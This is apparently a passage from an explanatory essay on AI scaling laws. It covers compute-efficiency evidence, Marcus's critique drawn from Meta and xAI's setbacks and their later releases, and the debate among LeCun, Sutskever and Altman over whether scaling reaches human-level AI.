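The periods were also short. The main analysis grouped models into those released up to June 2024 and those released in each of the next three quarters, ending in March 2025. If methods became three times as efficient each year, three months of progress would have the same effect as only 1.3 times as much compute. On a benchmark where ten times as much compute adds 10 points, that would raise the limit by about 1.2 points. The test could easily miss an improvement of that size, so its results are compatible with steady gains in efficiency.

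Zhang and colleagues compared periods only across the range of compute they shared, so their curves describe what developers had achieved at scales already in the data and do not test whether scores keep rising in larger runs. Using a model's compute did improve the forecasts. The average error in coverage was 2.2 percentage points with the S-shaped curve and 3.6 points with a flat limit that ignored compute.

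Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the upper limit of scores for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. A disappointing model trained with a lot of compute may therefore reflect one company's poor data or training choices, while the best models with similar compute still improve.

### The failures at Meta and xAI

In March 2026, Gary Marcus argued in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* that disappointing results at Meta and xAI were evidence that scaling is not enough. He wrote that Meta's latest model was good but not great and fell short of what Mark Zuckerberg had hoped for. That same week, Elon Musk had admitted that xAI was "not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it from its foundations. Marcus called the two efforts among the most expensive scientific experiments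 in history.

Comparing Meta and xAI with their rivals is a poorly controlled test of scaling, because the companies differed in staff, data and methods. Marcus gave no training compute or measured loss for either company's models, and no forecast that the models had missed. Musk's explanation was that he had built xAI badly, which suggests that a better-run company could have done more with the same chips.

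The cases are better evidence for a narrower claim, that money and compute are not enough by themselves. Both companies could afford enormous data centres, and both had fallen behind competitors that used theirs better. Marcus calls his target "pure scaling", and his examples are some evidence against it.

Both companies soon released new models. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. In August, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.6 and claimed that it was as intelligent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*. If that claim is roughly right, xAI came close to the leading models within five months of publicly admitting failure. Better use of existing compute probably played a large part, because five months is a short time to build new data centres and train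 a much larger model from scratch. Such a recovery would fit Marcus's view that scale alone was insufficient, but not his suggestion that the whole approach had failed.

### Whether scaling would be enough

Many well-known sceptics do not claim that scaling has stopped working. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon, and described researchers who doubt that it leads to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling" large language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", this time with big computers.

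LeCun's objection to scaling could be right even if loss keeps falling exactly as scaling laws predict. He argues that language models learn from recorded text, whereas people learn by acting and seeing what happens. He wants a system that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, paired with another that acts and learns from the consequences. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is an early version of the idea, and a robot using it moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, is trying to extend this to planning in general, for which there is much less evidence so far.

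People need much less experience than machines to learn a skill. Transformer's writer passed a driving test after about 50 hours of practice, which at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, and still make odd mistakes. The ratio exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's system isn't a language model and a teenager brings years of watching the world to the first lesson. But scaling laws show a similar inefficiency in language models. Halving the error that comes from limited data takes about 12 times as much text with the 2022 exponent, and almost 7 times as much with the 2024 refit. This is consistent with LeCun's view that language models learn slowly from data. The disagreement is over whether companies can make up for it with more data, compute and better training.

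Sam Altman answered these critics in a talk at Stanford. "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. His main evidence was that an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture that capable people had long failed to resolve. He took this as proof that language models can discover new knowledge. He accepted that world models, which learn how actions change their surroundings, matter for robotics.

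That example is good evidence against the claim that language models only repeat their training data. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's argument, because most decisions in ordinary work can't be checked the way a proof can. Altman conceded much of this, saying that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring good judgment. METR's tests in November suggested the same.

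Altman has also said that he expects researchers to find a new architecture that improves on the transformer, the design behind current language models, as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, an earlier kind of network. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treated this as a retreat from Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build human-level AI. There is some tension between the two statements, but Altman can consistently expect a better design and still think that current language models are improving with scale. The transformer replaced the LSTM partly because it made better use of more compute, and if researchers find a successor, companies will probably fit a new scaling law to it and build larger versions.
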